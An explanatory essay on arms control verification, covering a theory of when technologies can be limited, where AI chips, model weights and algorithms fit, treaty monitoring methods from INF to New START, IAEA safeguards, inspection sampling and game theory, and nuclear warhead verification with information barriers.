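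The 1984 report is weak evidence, because the administration was developing its own anti-satellite missile and had reason to prefer a technical objection. The timing of the earlier talks is stronger evidence. The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were stalled, so hostility alone does not explain why those talks failed. In 1967, when satellites had few uses and were easier to tell apart, the two governments had also agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, without requiring inspections.

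### What the dataset can show

Vaynman and Volpe tested the argument on every type of weapon or weapon platform that they judged states to have used since about 1760. They drew up the list from earlier studies and government lists of sensitive technologies, and checked it against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five of the 24 technologies on the list, including rockets and drones, changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored both features as high or low, then studied what agreements states made or rejected and why.

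| Combination | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, low integration | 2 | 2 |
| Hard to distinguish, low integration | 6 | 3 |
| Easy to distinguish, high integration | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to distinguish, high integration | 5 | 1 |

States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes with distinguishable technology, but in only 4 of the 11 others. When the technology was easy to distinguish, integration made no difference to whether states reached an agreement, though it seems to have affected the type of monitoring. The count of agreements is generous because it includes terms that victors imposed on defeated countries and agreements that limited only a small part of a technology's use.

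Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. Some of the theory's predictions are loose, which weakens this evidence. Inspections of nuclear plants and the failure to agree on inspecting early rockets both count as strong support. So does the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles, although states may have had little reason to want one.

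Biological weapons fit the theory worst. They have been in the dead zone since the 1950s, when biotechnology began to spread through industry, but states banned them in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the ban has no verification system and that the Soviet Union violated it. Chemical weapons have the same scores as biological weapons (hard to distinguish, few military uses, many civilian ones), but states accepted intrusive inspections for them. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was mature and already heavily regulated, while biotechnology firms had more secrets to protect. This explanation is plausible, but they decided which concern mattered more by looking at how the negotiations went, so the two cases are not independent tests of the theory.

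Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones, and both were military. Vaynman and Volpe's concept of distinguishability does not cover this problem, because it concerns telling military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It also does not cover mobility or small size, which they treat as separate reasons for needing inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe ask how technology affects the chances of arms control if everything else is equal, and accept that the balance of power and domestic politics matter too. China, for example, seems unwilling to discuss limits until it catches up with the United States. If it catches up by building long-range missiles, the technology will not prevent a treaty, but the technology of space or cyber weapons could prevent one even between equals.

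They also left out components such as engines and semiconductors. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and had no agreements, but states have rarely had much to gain from limiting them, so including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is.

### A missile silo and a fermenter

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on AI and arms control, illustrates the theory with missile silos and fermenters. A silo is a deep, reinforced shaft that holds one missile. It takes months to dig, satellites can photograph the work, and the finished silo stays where it is. No civilian business needs one. Photographs are therefore enough to count a country's silos, and the number of silos limits how many missiles of that kind the country can have ready to fire. The photographs do not show how the missiles work or how accurate they are.

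A fermenter, a tank in which microbes grow in a warm nutrient liquid, can produce beer, a vaccine or the pathogen for a biological weapon. Satellite images cannot show what is growing in it, and counting tanks doesn't help because legitimate companies own so many. Even an inspector on site would need samples, production records and conversations with the staff to learn what a tank is used for. At a drug company, those samples and records may contain the firm's most valuable secrets, such as its microbial strains and their ideal growing conditions. Switching from permitted to forbidden work can also be quick, although turning a pathogen into a usable weapon remains difficult.

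The comparison is a little unfair because it uses the easiest kind of missile to monitor and one of the hardest kinds of equipment. A missile on a truck is just as clearly military as one in a silo, but it is much harder to find. Finding an object and knowing what it is for are separate problems, and for AI one is often easier than the other.

### Where AI fits

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe placed AI as a whole in the dead zone and called the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". They expected the signs of military use to be hidden in software, and the same software to spread through armies and economies. But AI's components differ in how easily outsiders can find them, recognise their purpose and inspect them safely.

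*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the components. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rated distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for hardware. These ratings are one person's judgements rather than measurements. The table below builds on them and adds what an inspection could expose.

| Component | Can outsiders find it? | Can they tell its purpose? | What could inspection expose? | Closest historical case |
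|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Usually, if the site is large | Rarely | Total capacity, bottlenecks, secret projects | Space technology, or tanks if a rule limits all large users |
| Model weights | Rarely | Rarely | The model itself | Space technology |
| Algorithms | Rarely | Almost never | Methods that also improve other models | Space technology |
| Fielded military systems | Often | Usually for hardware, rarely for software | Weak points and related weapons | Tanks for hardware, space technology for software |

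The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large data centres are easy to find. But according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors would find no physical traces that separate permitted from prohibited computations. Hickey suggested that the type of chip could be a clue, since battlefield equipment often needs durable chips more than fast ones. This helps little with military planning or research, which can run in an ordinary data centre.

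How hard it is to limit AI training depends largely on what the agreement forbids. If it bans military training runs, inspectors must work out the purpose of each run, which puts data centres in the dead zone. If it limits every run above a compute threshold, inspectors must still measure the size of each run, but they don't need to know its purpose. The main worry is then what else they might learn. Daley notes that they could discover how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do national-security work.

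This helps explain why *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) adds that new tools could do this without exposing state or company secrets. Neither claim shows that anyone could verify a ban on military uses of AI. But Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about computing power is also historically untested, since their appendix records no serious attempt to limit semiconductors or high-performance computers.

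Model weights are harder to limit than chips. The same file can answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence reports, and developers can adapt it to a new task for far less than the original training cost. As models become more general, their purpose becomes harder to infer. Inspection is also unusually risky because an inspector could copy the weights and leave with the model, which isn't possible with a tank. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors may easily confirm that a data centre can prevent chip theft, but not that it has the much stronger security needed to protect weights.

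Even with full access to an AI model's weights, inspectors might not be able to establish what the model can do. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, because methods for interpreting a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

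Algorithms are methods that people can carry in their heads. Researchers know the general principles, but companies keep the details secret. To prove that it was not using a forbidden algorithm, a developer might have to reveal the ones it did use, and a rival could use these to improve both its civilian and military models.

A fielded weapon is easier to recognise because outsiders can see a missile launcher or a large armed drone, watch tests and count units. Hickey therefore recommends limiting weapon platforms rather than models. But inspectors would have trouble confirming which model a weapon runs, since its owner could change the software after they left. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special hardware might one day help show that a particular drone is not military, but leaves open how other states could check that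 hardware without learning too much about the rest of the drone. Visible hardware can also become ambiguous. Vaynman and Volpe move drones into the dead zone from 2006, as cheap commercial drones spread.

Since distinguishability can fall, governments might also try to raise it. In their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. But a state planning to cheat would have a strong incentive to omit these markers. In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI rather than what they possess. Other countries could observe some violations without inspecting code, but only after the harm had occurred.

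### Why better sensors can make agreement harder

Besides being something states may want to limit, new technology changes how they monitor each other. Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that more effective monitoring can make agreements less likely, because a sensor that detects more violations may also collect more secrets.

One feature is how well states can monitor the technology unilaterally, meaning without the other side's consent. Better unilateral monitoring makes agreements easier. If a rival's satellites can already photograph a base, the state that owns the base reveals nothing more by letting those satellites check its compliance with a treaty.

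Another is that both sides can limit what a monitoring tool collects and prove that the limit works. A host can control where a human inspector walks, but not where the inspector looks or what he remembers. A fixed camera offers more control because both sides can agree on its position and resolution, while a secret or poorly understood tool offers very little.

Vaynman's third factor is concealment. Technology that hides violations increases the need for inspections, but hiding unrelated secrets makes inspections safer. Many tools hide both, so their overall effect may be hard to predict.

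She expects small satellites to help with verification because they are cheap and numerous, and because governments can use commercial images to prove a violation without revealing what their spy satellites can see. Drones help when they watch from outside a country's borders. A drone flying inside the country could leave its agreed route, and proving that it hadn't might require revealing how it works. 3D printing could let a state make banned parts in small workshops, but the state could also share its digital production files to show what it had made.

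AI ranks worst of the four. It can search satellite images far faster than people can, but the inspected state cannot know what an inspector's software might infer from apparently harmless data. Explaining the software could itself reveal military secrets. AI can also produce fake images that hide violations.

This forecast is based on reasoning, not on results from past treaties, because none of the arms control regimes Vaynman discusses had formally adopted AI for monitoring. Some of her 2021 doubts about AI's accuracy are now dated, but better analysis makes the espionage problem worse. Daley adds that an inspected state must consider what future systems might extract from data it hands over today. If it shares less as a result, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access.

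As a remedy, Vaynman proposes that rivals build monitoring tools together from the start, so that both know what the tools can collect. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on monitoring technology this way even when relations were tense. Even with a jointly built AI tool, each side could still analyse the results later with its own software.

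## How is compliance with a treaty checked?

Most treaties combine several methods of checking, because each method leaves gaps that another can partly fill. Each side usually starts by declaring what it has. The declaration is then checked using satellites and inspections, and some treaties add permanent monitors, tags or sensors. A few also let one party demand a visit to an undeclared site.

### Declarations and data exchange

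A declaration is a state's own account of its weapons, materials or factories. One of the most detailed is in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), which lists both sides' missiles base by base as of November 1, 1987. For example, the Soviet Union declared nine SS-20 missiles and nine launchers at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, and gave the base's coordinates. Both sides then updated their figures every six months and notified each other when they moved or destroyed missiles.

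A declaration by itself shows only what a government is willing to claim, but it makes later evidence easier to interpret. Under the INF Treaty, every intermediate-range missile had to be at a declared site or in transit for no more than 25 days until it was destroyed. A photograph of an SS-20 hidden in a forest far from any declared site would therefore have been strong evidence of a violation, even if nobody knew how many SS-20s existed.

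Frequent notifications also make lying harder, since each false report has to fit with all the others. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). A state avoids this difficulty if it keeps a hidden stock out of the reports entirely. Data exchange therefore works best against a state that wants to move, repair and train with its illegal weapons alongside its legal ones.

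### National technical means

The United States and Russia collect most of their information about each other's forces with their own satellites and sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). These work well for large, slow-to-move objects such as silos, submarines and bombers, but poorly for anything under a roof.

Treaties can make the satellites more useful. The INF Treaty banned interference with them and most deliberate concealment. It also addressed the risk that the Soviet Union would hide banned SS-20s at bases for the permitted SS-25. Six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to display the missiles at one of these bases. The Soviet Union then had six hours to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters and move the missiles into the open, where they stayed until twelve hours after the request.

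The last years of New START give some idea of how well remote monitoring works without inspectors. By 2024 Russia had admitted no inspectors for four years and had sent no treaty data since early 2023. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states that the US government was still highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But the government also judged that Russia was probably close to the limit on deployed warheads and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Satellites can photograph a missile but can't count the warheads inside its nose cone. The report adds that some uncertainty would have remained even with inspections and data.

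### Routine inspection

Routine inspections are visits to declared sites, usually at short notice and within an annual quota. Under the INF Treaty, the host had to bring inspectors to the site within nine hours, and up to ten could stay for 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. With a week to prepare, a host could have moved anything that did not match its declaration.

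The order of events during a visit also matters. At a New START missile base, the host had to declare its warheads before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. The State Department considers the risk of exposure a deterrent in itself.

Routine inspections miss undeclared sites. Their findings can also go out of date, since the host country may change the number of warheads on a missile after inspectors have counted them.

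### Continuous monitoring at factory gates

Inspectors can also live beside a factory and check what leaves it. The INF Treaty allowed each side up to 30 resident inspectors for as long as 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors to Magna, Utah. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant, according to the official American history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

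The American inspectors had to tell the permitted SS-25 from the banned SS-20 by the length of the second stage, which differed by only 20 centimetres. They measured outgoing vehicles and X-rayed the railcars that were large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20. Eight times a year they could also have a missile canister opened. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner, while the Soviet inspectors in Utah had four cameras and a long striped pole for measuring trucks.

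The X-ray machine caused a crisis in early 1990. Soviet officials objected to the tape storage, operating procedures and radiation safety rules, and delegations from both capitals flew to Votkinsk to settle the dispute, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Negotiators had agreed in principle to X-rays in 1987 but had left many details to the people on site.

Gate monitoring can show that no banned missile left a particular factory after the monitors arrived. It does not cover missiles made at other factories or those the plant had already shipped.

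### Tags and seals

A tag is an identifier, attached to a permitted weapon, that a cheater cannot easily copy or move to another weapon. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that tags turn a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items. Under a treaty that allows 500 mobile missiles, an inspector who sees 40 learns almost nothing about the total. But if the parties have issued exactly 500 tags, one untagged missile proves a violation.

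The tag has to be on a part that is hard to swap. A tag on a tank's fender would be useless because the owner could move the fender from tank to tank, so a tag on the turret would work better. Tags also don't help if the treaty is vague about what it limits. If soldiers had to carry tags and an inspector found an armed man without one, the host country could say he was a customs officer rather than a soldier.

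Inspectors still have to find the untagged weapons, and Fetter and Garwin calculate how often they would need to look. Suppose a country hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area and has a 20 per cent chance of finding each missile in the part searched. Each missile then has a 0.2 per cent chance of being found, and the inspection misses all 100 with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. Eight inspections over two years miss them all with probability 0.82⁸, or about 0.20, so the chance of detecting the violation is about 80 per cent.

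This result holds only if the missiles are scattered. If the cheater kept all 100 in one spot, each inspection would have at most a 1 per cent chance of searching there, and eight inspections at most about 8 per cent. But a hundred missiles in one place would be easier for a satellite to notice and for an enemy to destroy.

START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, used a simple form of tagging. American monitors stationed at the Votkinsk missile plant read a unique identifier inscribed on each missile that left, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Some inspected countries might not let anyone attach a tag to a nuclear warhead. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revives a proposal from the early 1990s to keep the tag separate from the warhead.

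Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since inspectors closed it. One type used by the IAEA contains a bundle of optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. Light shone through the bundle then produces a unique pattern, which inspectors photograph and later check against a new photograph. If the seal is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again, but any mistake in the original measurement remains.

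### Remote sensor networks

The test ban's International Monitoring System can detect a banned nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. The planned network includes 170 seismic stations for vibrations in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations for sound in the oceans and 60 infrasound stations for very low-pitched sound in the air. Another 80 stations collect radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to detect radioactive gas. Sixteen laboratories analyse the samples.

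Seismic signals show where and when an explosion took place and roughly how large it was. Analysts can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions while an earthquake makes rock slip along a fault. But a large chemical explosion produces much the same vibrations as a nuclear one, so analysts need radioactive traces to prove that a test was nuclear.

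North Korea's underground nuclear tests show how much harder it is to detect radioactive gas than seismic waves. Its first test, in 2006, was smaller than a kiloton, but seismic stations recorded it within minutes. A station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from the test about two weeks later. The monitoring network found no xenon after a larger test in 2009, and a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the 2013 test.

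A state could also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. American experiments in a Mississippi salt dome in the 1960s suggested that this can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so a one-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 14 tons. The state would have to dig the cavity without attracting attention and keep the gas from leaking out.

### Challenge inspection

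All of these methods leave a state free to cheat somewhere nobody is watching. A challenge inspection lets one party demand a visit to a place it suspects, declared or not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter, and the inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless both sides extend it.

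Those 108 hours could be enough to remove a small quantity of chemicals, though probably not to dismantle a production line or clean every trace from its pipes. The inspectors also have to know where to go, so a challenge depends on earlier intelligence that the accuser may not want to reveal.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. Governments may fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return, or that a fruitless search would appear to clear a guilty one. The threat of inspection may also deter violations well enough that nobody has needed to request one. With no examples to study, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

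### How four regimes combine the methods

| Regime | What parties declare | Inspections allowed | Inspections carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Missiles, launchers, bases | 20 a year at short notice for each side, later 15, then 10; others to check the initial data, destruction and closures | 851 by both sides, 1988–2001 |
| New START | Missiles, bombers, launchers, warhead totals | 18 a year for each side | 328 by both sides, 2011–2020 |
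| Chemical Weapons Convention | Stockpiles, weapons plants, relevant industry | Routine visits by an international agency; challenge inspections | 241 at industrial sites in 2019; no challenge inspections |
| Test ban | Large chemical explosions, voluntarily | On request after entry into force, if 30 of 51 council members agree | None |

The INF Treaty relied most heavily on inspectors at the beginning. In the first 90 days, American teams carried out 115 inspections to check the Soviet declaration of 133 sites, as Ambassador Steven Steiner recalled in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The treaty's quotas allowed each side only 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. According to Steiner, the United States carried out 540 inspections of all kinds and the other parties 311. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists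 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side, but 851 is the sum of Steiner's two figures, so the fact sheet seems to have listed the combined total as the American one.

The INF Treaty continued without inspections after May 2001, and the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. They no longer needed an accurate count of missiles because the treaty banned a whole class of them. A single sighting would have been enough to show a violation, and a cheater could not have passed off training or repairs as legal activity.

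Inspectors under New START had to verify weapon counts well above zero. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) explains that they could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The treaty provided for no permanent monitors at factory gates. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and critics complained about the drop. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top American military officer, replied that the new treaty allowed "almost twice as many inspections per facility", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The number of inspections per site rose much less, from 0.4 (28 for 70 sites) to 0.51 (18 for 35). Mullen's claim holds only if each inspection at a base with deployed weapons counts as two, because inspectors gathered in one visit the information that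 had previously taken two.

The chemical weapons regime has to cover an entire civilian industry, so its checks vary with the danger of each chemical. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched the destruction of declared weapons continuously. Plants that make chemicals one step away from a weapon get 48 hours' notice of an inspection, while those that make chemicals with large commercial markets get 120 hours. For the less dangerous categories, no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year, so a country with 1,000 such plants would have at most 2 per cent of them inspected each year.

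Under the test ban, seismic stations would narrow the search to an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, where inspectors would look for radioactive gas and signs of drilling. But the treaty isn't in force, so nobody has the right to visit the site of a suspicious event, even though the sensor network can locate it.

### Nuclear safeguards

The numerical target of the IAEA's safeguards is to detect in time if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that this differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The time allowed for detection depends on how long it would take to turn the material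 into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |

An advisory group proposed the original goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

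Inspectors begin with the plant's accounts and calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year might measure it with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors want to catch a diversion 95 per cent of the time and accept a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 263 kilograms, which is 33 significant quantities. Accounting once a year is therefore far too weak at a plant of this size, and the IAEA has to add cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

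The IAEA reports that in 2023 it carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, checked 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and bought 1,768 commercial satellite images.

Timeliness is harder to achieve than quantity. Under highly idealised assumptions, a mid-sized commercial enrichment plant could turn its low-enriched uranium into ten significant quantities of bomb material in nine days, well before a monthly check. The IAEA gives more weight to quantity when it evaluates its own results, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017). This is defensible for small amounts taken slowly, but early warning would matter most if a state rushed to build a bomb.

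Inspectors also need access to meet the timeliness goal. The IAEA (2026) told its board that in March 2026, nine months after the attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran was still withholding reports and access that its safeguards agreement requires. The agency could not verify Iran's previously declared highly enriched uranium, which it is supposed to check every month.

Accounting for declared material cannot rule out a secret plant. Many states have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA has concluded that 75 states keep all their nuclear material in peaceful use, and it is still evaluating another 63 that have the protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

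### How many items must inspectors check?

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they take a random sample. Suppose that a state declares 100 items and 5 of the declarations are false. The chance that a sample of 20 misses all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

The numerator counts the ways all five false items can be among the 80 that nobody checks. The inspectors therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one false item. To reach 95 per cent, they have to check 45 items, or 95 if only one item is false.

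The share of false items matters much more than the total number of items. If a state declares 1,000 items and 50 are false, inspectors need only 57 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false item, because one in twenty is false. Sampling is therefore an efficient way to detect widespread cheating, but it is nearly useless for finding a single false item.

This is why safeguards need a significant quantity. If each of 100 containers holds 2 kilograms of plutonium, a thief could take 8 kilograms by emptying four of them, and 44 random checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. But the thief could also take 80 grams from every container. Every container checked would then be slightly light, and inspectors would need a more accurate instrument rather than a larger sample to detect the theft.

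The same reasoning applies to New START, under which inspectors could count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. If Russia had overloaded 5 per cent of its missiles, ten random counts would have had about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one. Over three years the chance would have risen to 79 per cent, assuming Russia kept the extra warheads in place.

### The inspection game

A potential cheater knows these odds and can decide whether the risk is worth taking. Game theorists have studied this problem since at least 1962, when Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an inspector with a limited number of visits. In a simple version, compared with complying, a state gains 4 from an undetected violation and loses 12 if it is caught. An inspection always detects a violation. The other side loses 1 by inspecting, 20 from an undetected violation and 10 from a detected one.

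Neither side can follow a predictable plan. If inspectors always come, the state complies and the inspections are wasted, but if they never come, it cheats. So both sides randomise, and in equilibrium each makes the other indifferent between its options. If inspectors come with probability p, the state's expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − p) − 12p, which is zero when p is 25 per cent. If the state cheats with probability q, an inspection saves the other side 10q on average, which equals its cost of 1 when q is 10 per cent.

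A heavier penalty does not reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If the state loses 24 when caught, inspectors need to come only 14 per cent of the time, but the state still cheats 10 per cent of the time, because the probability of cheating, q, depends only on the inspecting side's costs. Halving the cost of inspections reduces q to 5 per cent.

The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspecting side does better if it can commit in advance to an inspection rate. If it announces that it will inspect 26 per cent of the time and the state believes it, cheating leaves the state worse off on average, so the state complies. A standing agency with its own budget can make such an announcement more credible if it keeps inspecting after years of finding no violations.

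In general, deterrence requires

probability of detection ≥ gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + loss if caught)

In the example the threshold is 25 per cent, and with 5 false items among 100, six random checks would be enough to reach it. If the gain were 12 and the loss 4, the threshold would be 75 per cent and inspectors would need 24 checks. The right number therefore depends on how much the state wants to cheat and on what other governments would do if they caught it, and there is nothing special about 95 per cent. Outsiders can only estimate these two factors.

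Inspection quotas complicate the problem because an inspection deters cheating only until inspectors have used it. Suppose inspectors have one visit for two years and the state can cheat once. The state gains 1 if it cheats successfully, loses 1 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it complies. If inspectors visit in the first year, the state can safely cheat in the second. Their best plan is to visit in the first year with probability one-third and otherwise wait until the second. The state can still expect to gain one-third of a point by cheating, so one visit is not enough to deter it.

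### Measuring verification intensity

Treaties differ so much that researchers usually compare them by describing them one by one. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, brought together about 60 people for two days to work with its data on arms control and AI. In *Trust but Quantify*, one team (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how intensive verification is, scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They wanted to find out whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification.

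The score combines six variables: the number of checking mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections are automatic, the rules on national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access get the most weight. An interactive tool lets users change the weights.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
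| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (surveillance flights, 1992) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these exceptions better than the weapons' risk does. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar ability to carry them out. This explanation seems reasonable, but the team did not measure political conditions, so the scores can't be used to test it.

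Some of the rankings are hard to accept. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties send observers to any station at any time, yet it scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A score based on counting mechanisms can undervalue one very strong right. The scores are also given to more decimal places than a two-day exercise could support.

Another limit is that the article does not explain why the team scored these 31 agreements, when the centre's database contains 128 (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). The score also measures what a treaty provides for rather than what happens in practice. New START, for example, ranks second although it had no inspections after March 2020.

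Wan and colleagues suggest that rules for advanced AI should start with reporting and with checks triggered by particular events, because deep access to models and training data would be harder to justify. Their scores offer little direct support for this, since they measure how much scrutiny a treaty allows, not whether greater scrutiny prevented cheating.

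## How can inspectors check something without learning its secrets?

Confirming that an object is a real nuclear warhead is probably the hardest inspection problem in arms control, because the measurements that would prove it could also reveal the design. Nuclear treaties have avoided the problem by counting missiles, bombers and silos. New START inspectors counted covered objects on a missile without testing what was under the covers. That was reasonable, since a state gains little by putting dummy warheads on its missiles. But under a treaty that required states to dismantle stored warheads, a state could hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

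### Attributes and templates

An attribute check tests whether an object has properties that any weapon of its kind should have, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so detectors can measure it through a sealed container. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this method is weak because the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. If a warhead contains 4 kilograms and the threshold is 2, the host can keep almost half the plutonium and still pass the check.

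A template check compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead. It is harder to fool and can tell one type of warhead from another. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that one American system's template is just 16 numbers, one for each energy band into which it sorts gamma rays. The system grew out of one that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to identify plutonium cores in containers.

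But inspectors need a reason to believe that the reference warhead is genuine. The usual proposal is to pick one at random from a deployed missile. The two sides must then guard the warhead or its template between inspections.

### Why neither side can trust the machine

Both kinds of check collect classified data. An information barrier, which combines shielding, simplified electronics and procedures, lets only a yes or no out of the machine. The detector records the radiation, a computer compares it with the threshold or template, and a green or red light comes on.

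The host has to be sure that the machine leaks nothing beyond its result, and the inspectors have to be sure that a green light reflects a real measurement. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser describe a hidden "trapdoor" that could make the machine accept fakes, and an unnoticed "side channel", such as a stray radio signal, that could carry secrets to the inspectors. The machine usually stays with the host between inspections, which gives the host time to alter it. But if the inspectors could take it apart to check for changes after it had measured a warhead, they might find classified data inside.

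Random selection can partly guard against tampering. If the host supplies several identical machines, inspectors can randomly choose one for the measurement and take another apart. American engineers also built a system between 2005 and 2008 from ordinary commercial parts, using "blind buying" so that sellers would not know which parts to tamper with.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for international inspectors to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while its shape or composition was still classified. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants considered verifying that items were warheads or warhead parts, but decided against it because they thought it would raise far greater security concerns. Instead, a machine would check three attributes: the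 presence of plutonium, a mass above an agreed minimum, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which is typical of weapons material.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a measuring system with two modes. In "open" mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In "secure" mode, they saw only indicator lights. The measuring computer received no signal indicating which mode was on, so it could not be programmed to give accurate results only when inspectors could check them. If anyone opened the machine in secure mode, a separate device cut the power and erased the memory.

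American laboratories demonstrated prototypes in 1999 and 2000. The prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the machines could not display what was wrong, and engineers took a long time to trace them. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, connected through a barrier that would assure inspectors that the host was not tampering with the machine.

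The project ended in 2002, after the Bush and Putin administrations had lost interest. Its final report found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That was optimistic, because the Russian version of the machine was not finished until 2009.

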